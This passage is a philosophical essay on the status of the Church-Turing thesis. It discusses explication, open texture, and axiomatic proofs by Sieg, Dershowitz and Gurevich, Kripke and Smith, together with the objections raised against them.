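Gödel thought such a definition could be right or wrong because the sharp concept of a mechanical procedure had been there all along. He told Hao Wang this, and compared Turing's clarification of the concept to seeing an animal first from far away and then from nearby. He called Turing's definition "both correct and unique" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He added that nobody who understood the question and knew the definition could decide for a different concept.

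This view fits how logicians reacted to Ackermann's function. They recognized that it was calculable, rather than deciding to call it so, and saw that primitive recursion had been too narrow all along. The view would also explain why Church, Turing and Post arrived at the same class of functions from such different starting points.

It is hard to tell whether we are perceiving a concept or choosing one. In the same conversations with Wang, Gödel held that a mechanical procedure need not always terminate, so the partial recursive functions fit the notion better than the general recursive ones. Yet Church required a value for every argument, and the usual criteria for an effective method still include reaching a result in finitely many steps. Both notions are precise, and neither looks like an unclear perception of the other. Gödel could answer that these are two concepts and that we can perceive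 both, but then it is partly up to us which one we call "mechanical procedure".

One can keep most of this view's appeal without supposing that anybody perceives concepts. It is enough if the ordinary requirements on an effective method, when stated carefully, settle whether each function is effectively calculable.

### Explication

Explication in Carnap's sense, which Quinon recommends for dealing with deviant notations, is less demanding, because the exact concept need not be what people meant all along. Miranda Vilchis (2019), in *Carnapian Explication and the Canberra Plan's Conceptual Analysis*, attributes the method's recent revival to this willingness to revise concepts. In a passage quoted in *Explication Defended*, Carnap compared ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for a hundred purposes, though for some of them a special tool works better, such as the microtome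 that biologists use to cut very thin slices.

In 1950 Carnap named four standards for judging an explication, and general recursiveness does well by all of them:

1. Similarity to the old concept. Nobody has found a function that is clearly calculable but not general recursive, or the reverse.
2. Exactness. The definition by equations leaves no doubt about what the term means, even where nobody knows whether it applies.
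3. Fruitfulness. The normal form theorem and the negative solution of Hilbert's tenth problem both depend on the exact concept.
4. Simplicity, which mattered least to Carnap. Composition, primitive recursion and unbounded search are enough.

The standards also rule out some competitors. The primitive recursive functions are exactly defined, simple and useful, but they fail the test of similarity because they leave out Ackermann's function, which is effectively calculable. "Definable in arithmetic" fails the same test because it is too broad: it includes the halting function, which is not effectively calculable.

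Another advantage of treating the definitions as explications is that both Church's and Turing's can be good ones. They can hardly both give the meaning of "calculable", since Church's is about equations and Turing's is about machines. Smith suspects that Church at first saw his proposal roughly as a modest explication, while Turing thought that an analysis of computation compels us to accept the result.

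De Benedetto (2021), in *Explication as a Three-Step Procedure*, argues that the usual two-step picture of explication, from informal to exact, is too coarse for this case. Turing analysed what a human calculator can do. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov analysed algorithms in general, and his machines rearrange a network of linked symbols instead of moving along a tape. The two analyses led to different notions, which De Benedetto calls "computorability" and "algorithmability". A third step in the explication is supposed to make the difference visible.

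Explication cannot easily supply the support that proofs of unsolvability need. One of Carnap's examples was the zoologists' concept of a fish, which excludes whales although people used to count them as fish. The zoologists gave up some similarity to the old concept for a more fruitful one, as the method allows. If someone asks whether any fish suckles its young, a zoologist will say no, partly because the new concept excludes whales. But when a logician says that no effective method solves Hilbert's tenth problem, the reason must not be that Church's definition excluded such a method. Besides being useful and close to the old concept, general recursiveness has to cover every function that has an effective method. This is Church's thesis again, understood as a claim that can be true or false.

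### Between a theorem and a definition

In a popular article of 1954, *Solvable and Unsolvable Problems*, Turing gave an answer between the others. He maintained that any puzzle, such as one with sliding tiles, can be restated as a substitution puzzle, where the task is to turn one row of symbols into another by fixed replacements. He did not try to prove this, and wrote that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof", because its status is "something between a theorem and a definition". The statement is a theorem to the extent that we already know what counts as a puzzle, and a definition of "puzzle" to the extent that we don't.

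This is plausible for calculation too, but Turing did not say how much people already knew. Stewart Shapiro took up that question in a 2006 essay, *Computability, Proof, and Open-Texture*, using the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's idea of open texture, which Shapiro and Roberts (2019) also discuss. A word has open texture if there could be cases where neither its established use nor any other fact settles whether it applies. Waismann imagined a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but one day grows to a gigantic size, and nobody has ever needed a rule for whether it would still be a cat.

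Mathematical words can also have open texture. Leonhard Euler observed in the eighteenth century that in a polyhedron the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a square picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Earlier use of the word "polyhedron" did not determine whether the frame was one. Mathematicians settled the question by working on proofs of Euler's formula and finding out which definitions were worth having.

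Shapiro argued that "calculable" was in the same condition in the 1930s, and that the work of Church, Turing and their successors sharpened it. One example is the unlimited time and paper that everyone now grants the clerk. Ordinary calculations, such as adding up a bill, don't show whether a function is calculable if its values are too long to write out within the universe. On Shapiro's view, people had to decide not to limit how fast the work may grow.

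The decision to set no fixed limit on time and paper, however, seems to have come well before the 1930s. In 1900 Hilbert asked for a process with a finite number of operations and set no other limit. Allowing unlimited paper then requires no further assumption, because finitely many operations fill only finitely many sheets. Logicians treated Ackermann's function, which appeared in 1928, as calculable despite its enormous values. When computer scientists later introduced limits on growth, they gave the result new names, such as "feasible", and did not redefine "effective".

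A better example for Shapiro is the search behind Péter's objection, which always succeeds although nobody can prove that it will. Usage in the 1930s did not settle whether such a search counts as a calculation, and most logicians simply adopted the classical reading.

Smith likes Shapiro's account but thinks that it treats two steps as one. The first step goes from the everyday notion of what one can compute to the notion of an effective method, which assumes an idealised clerk and bans ingenuity. Smith agrees that this step involves some free decisions. The second goes from effective methods to Turing machines, and Church's thesis concerns only this step. Smith believes that the earlier decisions already fix the notion firmly enough to leave no choice here, and complains that Shapiro takes the opposite for granted. This criticism is fair, though the ban on ingenuity is the least exact of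 the requirements and so a good place to look for open texture that survived the first step.

Kalmár went further. In a passage that Boker and Dershowitz quote, he counted effective calculability among the concepts that "must remain pre-mathematical ones", because what falls under them keeps changing as mathematics develops. He therefore thought it a mistake to identify the notion permanently with any class of functions. The change he expected has not happened, since logicians count the same functions as effectively calculable today as they did in 1936.

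This stability is weaker evidence than it looks. Shen points out that the agreement between the intuitive and formal notions is a discovery only if people acquired the intuitive one independently, and hardly anyone now learns what an algorithm is before learning to program. Evidence of how much was already settled in the 1930s has to come from what people wrote before they had read Church and Turing, such as Hilbert's request of 1900.

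## Attempts to prove the thesis

Gödel suggested writing down what everyone accepts about calculability as axioms and seeing what follows, as another way to find out how much the ordinary notion already determines. He raised the idea with Church around the time he rejected lambda-definability.

Gödel did not propose axioms for effective calculability himself, and for a long time nobody found a convincing set. Kreisel called the search "one of the really important open problems", and in 1993 Joseph Shoenfield wrote that it had failed "despite strenuous efforts". *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis* (Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) quotes both and proposes its own axioms.

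A proof of this kind has two parts. One is a theorem, checkable like any other, that whatever satisfies the axioms yields only general recursive functions. The other is the disputed claim that every effective method satisfies the axioms. Shoenfield had shown in a 1967 textbook how easily such an attempt goes wrong. Like Church, he divided a calculation into steps, and he had to assume that the function leading from one step to the next is itself calculable. He admitted that the attempt "ends in circularity", but thought that a single step must be simple enough for us to expect it to be recursive. An axiomatic proof has to explain what makes a step simple without using the word "recursive".

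### Sieg's axioms for a human calculator

Wilfried Sieg based his explanation on Turing's clerk and reduced Turing's limits on the clerk to two principles, which Boker and Dershowitz quote. The clerk can immediately recognise only a bounded number of configurations (boundedness), and he can change only those he immediately recognises (locality).

To make this exact, Sieg represents each stage of a calculation as a finite set, whose members may be finite sets themselves, and so on down to basic objects without members. Gandy had done the same for machines. Sieg then supposes a fixed finite list of kinds of part and a fixed operation on them, and lays down three axioms:

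1. Each stage contains exactly one largest part of a listed kind. This is the part the clerk is working on.
2. The operation determines what replaces that part.
3. The next stage consists of the replacement and everything outside the old part.

The machine that adds 1 to a binary number fits this description. The part is the scanned square and its left neighbour, with the word "carry" or "stop" attached to the scanned square. Each square can hold 0, 1 or nothing, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 kinds of part. In 1011, the part is at first the last two digits, 11, with "carry" on the second. The operation replaces them with 10, moves "carry" to the 1, and leaves the first two digits of the number unchanged. Once the word is "stop", the operation changes nothing, so the stage repeats itself and Sieg counts the calculation as finished.

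Sieg proved that a Turing machine can compute any function that such a clerk can calculate. Because the list of kinds is finite, a finite table can specify the operation. A machine can keep a description of the whole stage on its tape, search for the part to replace, look it up in the table and write in the replacement.

The theorem makes Turing's argument exact, but the reasons for believing the axioms are still Turing's observations about sight and memory. Boker and Dershowitz remark that people who are not convinced by Turing are not usually convinced by Sieg either. The axioms do help with Gödel's objection that the number of states of mind might grow. In the example, a word on the paper replaces the state of mind, and whoever writes the instructions must provide a finite list of such words in advance.

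Sieg's account has two gaps. First, to connect his clerk with functions of numbers, he requires a "suitable" way of encoding arguments and decoding results, but he does not explain what makes one suitable. Shapiro's test of counting could fill this gap. Second, critics complain that nested sets are too special. Diagrams and tables are not nested sets. They can be coded as nested sets, but someone must then show that the coding does not change what the clerk can do.

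### Four postulates about algorithms

Dershowitz and Gurevich do not mention eyes or memory. Their postulates are about algorithms, and come to this:

1. **Sequential time.** An algorithm passes through a series of states, and each state determines the next one, if there is one.
2. **Abstract state.** A state is a collection of objects with functions and relations on them, which logicians call a structure. The names of the functions and relations form a fixed finite list. The collection of objects does not change during the calculation, and it makes no difference what the objects are, only how they are related.
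3. **Bounded exploration.** There is a fixed finite list of expressions such that, if all of them have the same values in two states, the algorithm changes both states in the same way.
4. **Arithmetical state.** At the start, the state contains the natural numbers, the truth values, elementary arithmetic and the arguments of the function. Everything else is blank.

Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor illustrates the postulates. In *Basic interactive algorithms*, Gurevich (2025) writes it as one rule for three quantities, a, b and d, repeated until d equals a. If b is greater than 0, the rule replaces a with b and, at the same time, b with the remainder when a is divided by b. Otherwise, it sets d to a.

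| State | a | b | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 30 | blank |
| 2 | 30 | 24 | blank |
| 3 | 24 | 6 | blank |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | blank |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Each state determines the next. The rule is applied to numbers, but it would work the same way on any other objects with the same arithmetic. For bounded exploration, five expressions are enough: 0, a, b, d and "the remainder of a divided by b". The next change depends only on their values, however large a is. The fourth postulate's arithmetic includes whole-number division, which gives 2 for 84 divided by 30, so one can find the remainder as 84 − 30 × 2 = 24.

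The third postulate is the most restrictive. For example, the instruction "find out whether any of f(0), f(1), …, f(n − 1) equals f(n)" violates it as a single step, because the number of values required grows with n. An algorithm can still make the comparisons one at a time. Gurevich recalls that the first two postulates occurred to him right away, but the third took him years.

### Why the starting state matters

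The first three postulates also apply to methods that do not operate on whole numbers. Euclid applied his algorithm to lengths, including pairs whose ratio is irrational. Ruler-and-compass constructions also satisfy the three postulates, provided the method specifies which point to take when there is a choice. In *Means-Fit Effectivity*, Gurevich (2020) calls such methods effective relative to their tools and proposes this as a useful notion separate from Church's thesis.

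The first three postulates still allow an algorithm whose initial state already contains an uncomputable function. For example, the state could contain the halting function h, and the whole algorithm could be "let d be h(n)". This takes one step and needs only the value of h(n), so it satisfies all three postulates. A stored table of all the values of h would cause the same problem. The fourth postulate therefore requires everything in the initial state except the arguments and the elementary arithmetic to be blank.

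Dershowitz and Gurevich also showed, from the first three postulates alone, that any function an algorithm computes can be built from the operations in its initial state, together with zero, adding 1 and a test of equality, by composition, primitive recursion and unbounded search. An algorithm can therefore compute a non-recursive function only if its initial state already includes one.

In his 2020 paper, Gurevich considers finitely many algorithms that call one another for results, possibly in a circle, and constructs a single algorithm that does the work of the first without calling any others. The new algorithm records which calculation is waiting for which result, and starts a fresh copy of an algorithm each time another one calls it.

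### From the postulates to recursive functions

The proof that the four postulates imply Church's thesis has three main steps.

1. Any algorithm that satisfies the first three postulates behaves, step for step, like a finite list of instructions of the form "if these expressions are equal and those are different, give this the value of that". Gurevich had proved this in 2000. Since it makes no difference what the objects are, the next change can depend only on which of the listed expressions have equal values. Five expressions can be equal or different in only 52 ways, so 52 cases are enough for Euclid's algorithm, and in fact far fewer will do. The new values must also be values of listed expressions, because the algorithm has no means of picking out any other object.
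2. Because the initial state is blank apart from the arguments and the arithmetic, the algorithm has stored only finitely many values at any stage. One can write them in a list and code the list as a number. Getting from one list to the next takes a limited amount of elementary arithmetic, so the function that does this is general recursive.
3. To calculate the function, one searches for the first stage at which the algorithm stops and reads off the answer. The result is a partial recursive function, and it is general recursive if the algorithm stops for every argument.

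In the other direction, register machines satisfy all four postulates, so every partial recursive function has an algorithm of this kind.

Church had to assume that the steps of a calculation are recursive. In this proof, this assumption follows from two simpler claims, that each step depends on a bounded number of values and that the calculation starts with nothing beyond elementary arithmetic. The proof also does not need Turing's assumption that a tape can replace any table or diagram, since a structure can represent these directly.

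The second postulate relies on experience. Mathematicians have described every kind of fixed situation they have studied as a structure, so it is reasonable to expect, though not certain, that they could do the same for any state of a calculation. Critics of the first postulate include Yannis Moschovakis, Kalmár's reviewer, who holds that an algorithm is a recursive definition and that a machine only implements it. Dershowitz and Gurevich answer that their postulates would then describe the implementations, which is enough for a proof about functions. The postulates do require someone to fix the order of the steps. The equations in Church's definition leave this order open, but a clerk has to choose one before starting.

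The fourth postulate has a more serious difficulty. People who calculate with numbers also use strings of digits, lists and diagrams, which elementary arithmetic does not contain. Dershowitz and Gurevich give a wider version, in which the initial state may contain other objects and operations, provided that the operations correspond to general recursive functions when the objects are coded as numbers. "Recursive" then appears in a premise as well as in the conclusion. Boker and Dershowitz acknowledge this "measure of circularity" and prefer their own postulate of 2005. It allows the initial state to contain only finite data and objects that each have exactly one name built from simple symbols, as the number two has the single numeral S(S(0)). They later proved that the two postulates, and a third approach by Wolfgang Reisig, lead to the same notion of effectiveness. The circularity therefore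 comes from one way of writing the postulate, and one can remove it.

### Shor's complaint about chance and quantum computers

Peter Shor, who found the quantum method for factoring numbers, criticised the 2008 proof in an online discussion that Gurevich quotes. Shor pointed out that its axioms cover neither probabilistic nor quantum computation, and concluded that "these axioms are actually false in the real world", although he thought the Church-Turing thesis was probably true. He also objected that readers have to justify the axioms themselves.

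In August 2025 Gurevich replied that there are two very different theses. In the logic of the 1930s to 1950s, effective calculation was deterministic, and the 2008 paper was only about that notion. It lists probabilistic methods among those the postulates are meant to exclude. Gurevich suspects Shor meant the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever is physically computable. He thinks this claim cannot be true and that nobody has yet formulated it convincingly.

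Gurevich is right about the thesis of 1936, since the instruction "toss a coin" does not tell a clerk what to write. He prefers to treat a method with free choices as a deterministic one that queries an outside source. For example, to draw a tangent to a circle with centre p from a point q outside it, one draws a second circle with diameter pq, chooses one of the two points where the circles meet, and joins it to q. The person drawing supplies the choice, and every other step is determined.

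Shor's examples limit what one can claim for the proof, because it does not apply to every device that people now call a computer. But they are not counterexamples to the thesis. Suppose we allow the clerk a coin, and count a function as computed if the right value appears with a probability of more than one half. He can compute the same function without the coin by working through all sequences of tosses, in order of length, until the sequences that lead to a single value have a total probability above one half, and that value is the right one. Quantum computers add no computable functions either, since a Turing machine can calculate the probabilities of their results.

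### Kripke's proof from completeness

Saul Kripke's proof, published in 2013, does not analyse the clerk or the states of an algorithm. He treats a calculation as a piece of reasoning. The instructions for doubling a number, for example, are two premises:

D(0) = 0
for every x, D(x + 1) = D(x) + 2.

With elementary facts about addition, they imply that D(3) = 6. Boker and Dershowitz report the argument, which in outline is this:

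1. A calculation is a deduction. The instructions are its premises, and an equation such as D(3) = 6 is its conclusion.
2. One can express the steps of any mathematical argument in first-order logic with a sign for equality. Kripke follows Martin Davis in calling this "Hilbert's thesis".
3. So the equation follows from the premises in first-order logic. By Gödel's completeness theorem, whatever follows in first-order logic has a formal proof.
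4. A general recursive function can list all formal proofs from given premises. To calculate D(3), one searches the list for a proof of an equation between D(3) and a numeral.

The search can't yield a wrong value, because the premises are true of D and formal proofs preserve truth. Turing's second argument already contained the last step. Kripke's first two steps add a reason to think that every calculation can be carried out in Hilbert's calculus, which Turing's argument lacked.

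Nothing follows logically from a command, so to treat a calculation as a deduction, one restates each instruction as a description. "Replace (a, b) with (b, r)" becomes "if the pair at one stage is (a, b), then the pair at the next stage is (b, r)". If the method is exact, these descriptions and the starting pair imply what the clerk will write at every stage. Nothing about the clerk's answer follows from inexact instructions such as "toss a coin" or Kalmár's "try to prove it by any correct means". If the steps of a program do not follow from its instructions, Kripke writes, "I don't regard it as a computation at all". This requirement fits the usual criteria for an effective method well, but it makes the first premise partly a decision about how to use the word "computation".

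Hilbert's thesis is more doubtful as a claim about all of mathematics. First-order logic cannot express "for all properties", a phrase that lets one state induction as a single axiom. Every truth of arithmetic follows from the resulting axioms, including every value of the halting function. However, no effective method can generate everything that follows in this wider sense, so these consequences are not calculations. Kripke's proof needs Hilbert's thesis only for the steps a person takes when following instructions. Each step leads from a few statements about what is on the page to another such statement. For familiar methods, one can confirm this by writing out the steps.

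The computer scientist Michael Rabin objected that the proof is circular. Someone who doubts Church's thesis may suspect that people can check proofs in some stronger logic by an effective method that no Turing machine can imitate. Calculations in that logic need not be expressible in first-order logic. Rabin added that he would be just as surprised by a calculation that first-order logic cannot express as by a machine more powerful than Turing's.

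I think "circular" is too strong. Hilbert's thesis does not mention recursive functions, and the evidence for it is largely independent, since mathematicians have expressed an enormous amount of reasoning in set theory, whose usual logic is first-order. But Rabin is right that the proof cannot convince someone who takes the stronger logic seriously, because that person has no reason to grant Kripke's second premise.

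### Does Hilbert's thesis follow from Turing's?

In *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (July 2026), Ladha, Luo and Tian are mainly concerned with which problems people can solve in a reasonable time, but they also reverse Kripke's argument and claim that Hilbert's thesis follows from Turing's. They reason that deduction corresponds to computation, and that by Turing's thesis a Turing machine can carry out any computation. Each step a Turing machine takes has a corresponding step in first-order logic, so first-order logic can express any deduction.

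Ladha and colleagues' derivation needs every deduction to be a computation, whereas Kripke claims only that every computation is a deduction. They take deduction and computation to be equally general, and say that this makes no difference to Kripke's argument. They are right about that, but their own derivation depends on the assumption. Finding a deduction can take ingenuity, which an effective method must not require. One could replace the claim that every deduction is a computation with a safer one, that *checking* a fully written-out proof is a computation.

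Even then, the last step gives the wrong theorem. Suppose a machine checks a proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. One can prove in first-order logic that the machine prints "correct" when given this proof. But that theorem is about the machine, not the reasoning about triangles that Hilbert's thesis concerns. Turing's thesis does imply a weaker result: if people can check the proofs of a theory by rote, then a general recursive function can list its theorems.

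Ladha and colleagues write that their derivation would become a proof of Hilbert's thesis if one could also show that no major fragment of first-order logic can encode the power of a Turing machine. This looks unpromising, because the restricted class of formulas in Church's 1936 note is already such a fragment. Even a complete derivation would not strengthen Kripke's proof, since anyone who accepts Hilbert's thesis because of Turing's thesis can't use it to support Turing's.

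### Trapping the informal notion

In 1967 Kreisel showed how to prove something about an informal notion without first defining it. His example was the validity of arguments in first-order logic. Every argument with a formal proof is informally valid, and no informally valid argument has a counterexample among the structures that set theory describes. By the completeness theorem, every argument without such a counterexample has a formal proof. An argument is therefore informally valid exactly when it has a formal proof, or equivalently when it has no such counterexample.

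Peter Smith, who had defended the possibility of a proof against Kleene, applies this "squeezing argument" to calculability in his textbook on Gödel's theorems:

1. Every general recursive function is effectively calculable.
2. Every effectively calculable function is computable by a machine of the kind that Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Uspensky described.
3. Every function that such a machine computes for all arguments is general recursive.

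The first premise is the converse of Church's thesis, and the third is a theorem, so the dispute is about the second. A Kolmogorov-Uspensky machine works on a network of linked symbols, which can grow without limit. The network has finitely many kinds of symbol, and each symbol has at most a fixed number of links. At each step, the machine replaces a patch of bounded size with another, according to a finite table. A tape is a network in which each square has two neighbours, and squared paper is one in which each square has four, so the machine can work on Turing's sheet of paper without first copying it onto a tape.

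Kolmogorov and Uspensky found it plausible that every algorithm satisfies their definition as it stands. Dershowitz and Gurevich disagree, because some algorithms use networks with no limit on the number of links. This criticism does not affect Smith's argument, because his second premise is about functions. A Kolmogorov-Uspensky machine only needs to compute the same function as the algorithm, even if it does so in a different way.

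If its premises are true, the squeezing argument also shows where the repaired version of Kleene's argument fails. A borderline case of calculability would be a function that meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, and there are no such functions.

### A new thesis in place of the old one?

Copeland and others object that all these proofs merely replace one thesis with another. If Sieg's axioms are true of every human calculator, Church's thesis follows, but nobody has proved that they are. Boker and Dershowitz likewise say that the natural criticism of their own approach is that it "moves the goalpost".

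The objection is correct, but it applies to every proof that has premises. The premises should be easier to judge than the conclusion. Church's assumption about steps was no easier to judge, because for a one-step calculation it amounted to the thesis itself. Bounded exploration is easier to judge, because it does not refer to recursive functions and one can test it on methods already known to calculate recursive functions. Programmers have described whole programming languages, including C and Java, as machines of Gurevich's kind without changing how the languages work. This is evidence about how algorithms proceed, whereas Kleene's inductive evidence was about which functions they calculate.

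Axioms can seem evident and still be false. A logician of the early 1920s might have proposed, for example, that a clerk must know before beginning any repetition how many times to repeat. This axiom seems harmless and guarantees that every calculation ends, but it also implies that every calculable function is primitive recursive. Ackermann's function would have refuted this "proof" and shown which axiom was false, since the three equations for A don't give the number of repetitions in advance. The axioms of Sieg and of Dershowitz and Gurevich avoid this mistake because they place no limit on the length of a calculation, but they could still contain others.

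Anyone who believes in a calculable function that is not general recursive now has to say which premise it violates.

| Proof | What the calculation would have to contain |
|---|---|
| Sieg | A step in which the clerk recognises or changes something outside any fixed finite list of kinds |
| Dershowitz and Gurevich | A step that depends on no fixed finite list of expressions, or a basic operation that is not recursive |
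| Kripke | A step that does not follow from the instructions by first-order logic |
| Smith | Something that no series of bounded changes to a network can reproduce |

This is most useful to someone who merely suspects that Church and Turing overlooked a method. They can't check every possible method, but they can consider whether a clerk could ever take a step of one of these kinds.

The proofs are less effective against Gandy's imagined new rule with irreducible steps. Dershowitz and Gurevich allow only undeniably computable operations at the start, and expect people to build anything more complicated from them. Someone who believes in irreducible steps will reply that the new rule can't be built this way. The proofs also show how strange the rule would have to be. A clerk would have to apply it by rote, in a single act, to an unlimited variety of cases, even though no finite table or series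 of smaller steps accounts for the results.

The proofs would not have persuaded Kalmár, because each depends on the assumption that a method has one finite set of instructions for all arguments, a requirement he rejected. He could have accepted all the theorems and still denied that their axioms describe everything he called calculable.
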